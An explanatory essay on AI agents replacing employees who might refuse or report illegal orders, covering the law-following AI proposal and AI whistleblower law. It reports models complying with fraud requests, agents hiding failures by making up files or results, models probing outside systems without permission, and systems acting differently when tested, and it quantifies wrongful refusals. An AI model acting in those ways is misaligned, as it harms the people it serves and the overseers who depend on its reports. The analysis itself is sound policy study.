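Five copies of one AI model are likely to respond in much the same way. If the model complies with a request to help commit fraud 95% of the time, the fraud goes ahead nearly 95% of the time, however many copies it needs. For five employees, a 1% chance that all of them comply is too low an estimate for most frauds, because employees influence one another and managers choose whom to involve. But a manager who needs five people still has to worry about whether each will comply and what each might say afterwards.

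### What has changed with newer models

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more often. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the later models more strongly to please their users. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems interact, predicts that dishonesty will increase for the same reason, although it relies partly on the same experiments.

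Customers may also prefer models that obey dishonest orders. When participants in the Nature study chose agents based on their past reports, they preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a market in which people's choices determine which AI agents spread. If buyers behave as the participants did, a developer whose model refuses dishonest orders could lose business to one whose model obeys.

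AI agents can also mislead the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks with obstacles to completing them. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results or making up files, and instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. An honest manager might therefore learn less about problems from AI agents than from employees willing to deliver bad news.

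Illegal acts that nobody ordered have become a more pressing concern since the Nature experiments. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed during 2026 that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. These incidents don't provide a rate that can be compared with the experiments, but they mean that developers have to prevent models both from obeying illegal orders and from using illegal methods to carry out lawful ones.

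### The proposal for law-following AI

If companies and governments replace employees who might refuse illegal orders, they could use AI systems that would refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for "only within the bounds of the law." They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about a government staffed by AI henchmen, which would find it much easier to abuse its power. Suing afterwards may not help, because legal immunities often protect the state and its agents. They therefore want the strictest rules in high-stakes settings such as government, where AI agents would have to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

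The law now addresses its commands to people, even when it regulates a company. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those that apply to humans, and would legally require that agents be designed to meet them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the resulting status as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that an agent could have duties without gaining a person's full rights. Because an AI agent has no savings to lose and no fear of prison, these duties would matter mainly as a standard for judging the agent's design and the people responsible for it.

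Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, an approach that works badly for rules that depend on words such as "reasonable". Current models can read the laws directly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the laws that apply, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in difficult cases. They note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, and they see the proposal as an addition to holding developers and users liable for harm.

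#### How could anyone tell that a system complies?

A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that before governments give AI agents power, they should verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to. The longer article considers rules that apply before anyone uses an agent and penalties that apply afterwards.

Testers could give a system a large number of illegal orders in realistic settings and count how often it complied. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a system that obeyed 3 in every 1,000 illegal orders would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 in a test ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). The system might also recognise the test and comply less than usual, so testers would need to check its behaviour in ordinary use as well.

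The idea is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) presents their arguments, but not as a consensus.

### Unclear laws, lawful harm and altered systems

Lawyers often disagree about what is legal, which makes it hard to decide what an AI system should refuse. If it refused every doubtful instruction, it would be useless to a tax adviser, but if it accepted every arguable one, it would refuse very little. Limiting the duty to serious and fairly clear offences makes the decision easier, but even a low error rate would still produce many wrongful refusals. Suppose a company gives its AI systems a million instructions a year, of which 100 are seriously illegal. The systems refuse 99 of those, but also wrongly refuse 0.5% of the lawful instructions, or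 about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of all refusals would then be justified. Managers would soon see refusals as faults and ask for a way to override them.

The law also permits a lot of harm. The example company may lawfully replace 2,600 people, and a law-following system would draft their dismissal letters. Suppose a benefits agency adopts a harsh but legal rule that cuts off anyone who misses a single letter. Some officials would apply it slowly, ring claimants before the deadline or tell a newspaper about the results. A law-following system would apply it to everyone on the first day. A government that can rewrite the law can also make the system obey orders the system would previously have refused, unless the orders violate a constitution that the government cannot easily change.

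A company might get around an AI system's refusal without changing the system. A manager could split an illegal plan into steps that each look lawful and give them to separate copies of the model. Employees can also take part in a crime without seeing all of it, but they talk to their colleagues and may work out what is going on.

Owners could also retrain the model, remove its instructions to obey the law, or switch to one without such limits. This is easiest with models that anyone can download and modify. A law could forbid such changes, but an inspector would have to find out about them. Employees are the most likely to know, and they may need protection to come forward.

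### Whistleblower protection at AI companies

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve illegal conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The company backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little help, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

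California responded in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers may not retaliate against any employee who reports a violation, including a misleading statement about safety, to the authorities. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

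That second protection is narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may have to decide which employees qualify. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from certain causes, such as a model that helps make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The protection doesn't cover an employee who thinks a cyberattack directed by a person could kill thousands. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

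SB 53 protects employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who leak to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on what they have done about the report. Officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that this does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. At a company like Anthropic, the channel could give the trust-elected directors a source of information that management does not control.

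The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat, because SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer and lets an employee who wins recover legal fees.

This could matter in disputes such as one at OpenAI in January 2026. The company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said her objection had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

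Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The omission is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to test whether their models are dangerous.

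#### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect current employees, former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

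If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they have promised closer oversight of AI companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace California's rules for advanced AI with federal ones. By December, one of its authors was rewriting it to override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

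#### Fewer people who know

SB 53 protects current employees, so it does little for someone AI has already replaced. The federal bill would let former staff speak more safely about what they saw, but they cannot report what happened after they left. No whistleblower law can help if AI has replaced everyone who could have made a report.

Suppose a tenth of the example company's employees learn of some wrongdoing, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With $N$ people who know, the chance of at least one report is

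$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

Cutting staff from 3,000 to 400 reduces the number of people who know from 300 to 40, and the chance that at least one of them speaks up from 95% to 33%. To restore the original chance, each of the 40 would have to be about seven times as likely to speak up. Stronger legal protection might persuade some of them, but people who have just watched most of their colleagues lose their jobs may be especially careful.

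In September 2026, California passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which Lau and colleagues describe as barring employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers. If a manager has to approve each dismissal, they can at least refuse to dismiss a whistleblower.

### To whom would a refusing AI system answer?

An applicant rejected by the example company's AI system cannot order it to stop, and could not do so even if the system were designed to follow the law. Legislators and courts decide what the law requires, and the developer trains the system to interpret it. The applicant benefits if the system refuses an order to discriminate, but has no right to make it refuse and may never learn that it refused.

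O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. This is a good argument in a democracy, where citizens can vote for people who will change the law but have no vote on the values that Anthropic or OpenAI gives a model. But the developer would still decide how the system handles unclear cases. If thousands of companies used the same model, one update could change what all of them were able to do. Employees' consciences are less predictable, but no company can change them all at once.

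Law-following AI would be most useful to people who already have strong rights. German employers need their works council's consent before they introduce software that can monitor staff, so a law-following system could refuse to switch the software on until the council agreed. The council would no longer have to discover the software and go to court. By contrast, the same system would rarely have grounds to refuse under a public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests, because nearly any informed decision by the directors is lawful.

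A refusal also does little for the public if only the manager who gave the order knows about it. An employee who refuses can describe the order years later, but a company can delete an AI system's records. The law could require companies to keep a record of refused orders that managers cannot alter, and to open it to a regulator, or to the works council where an order concerns staff. Most entries would be mistaken refusals. In the example with a million instructions, there would be about 5,100 refusals a year, and checking each for five minutes would take 425 hours, or about three months of one person's work.
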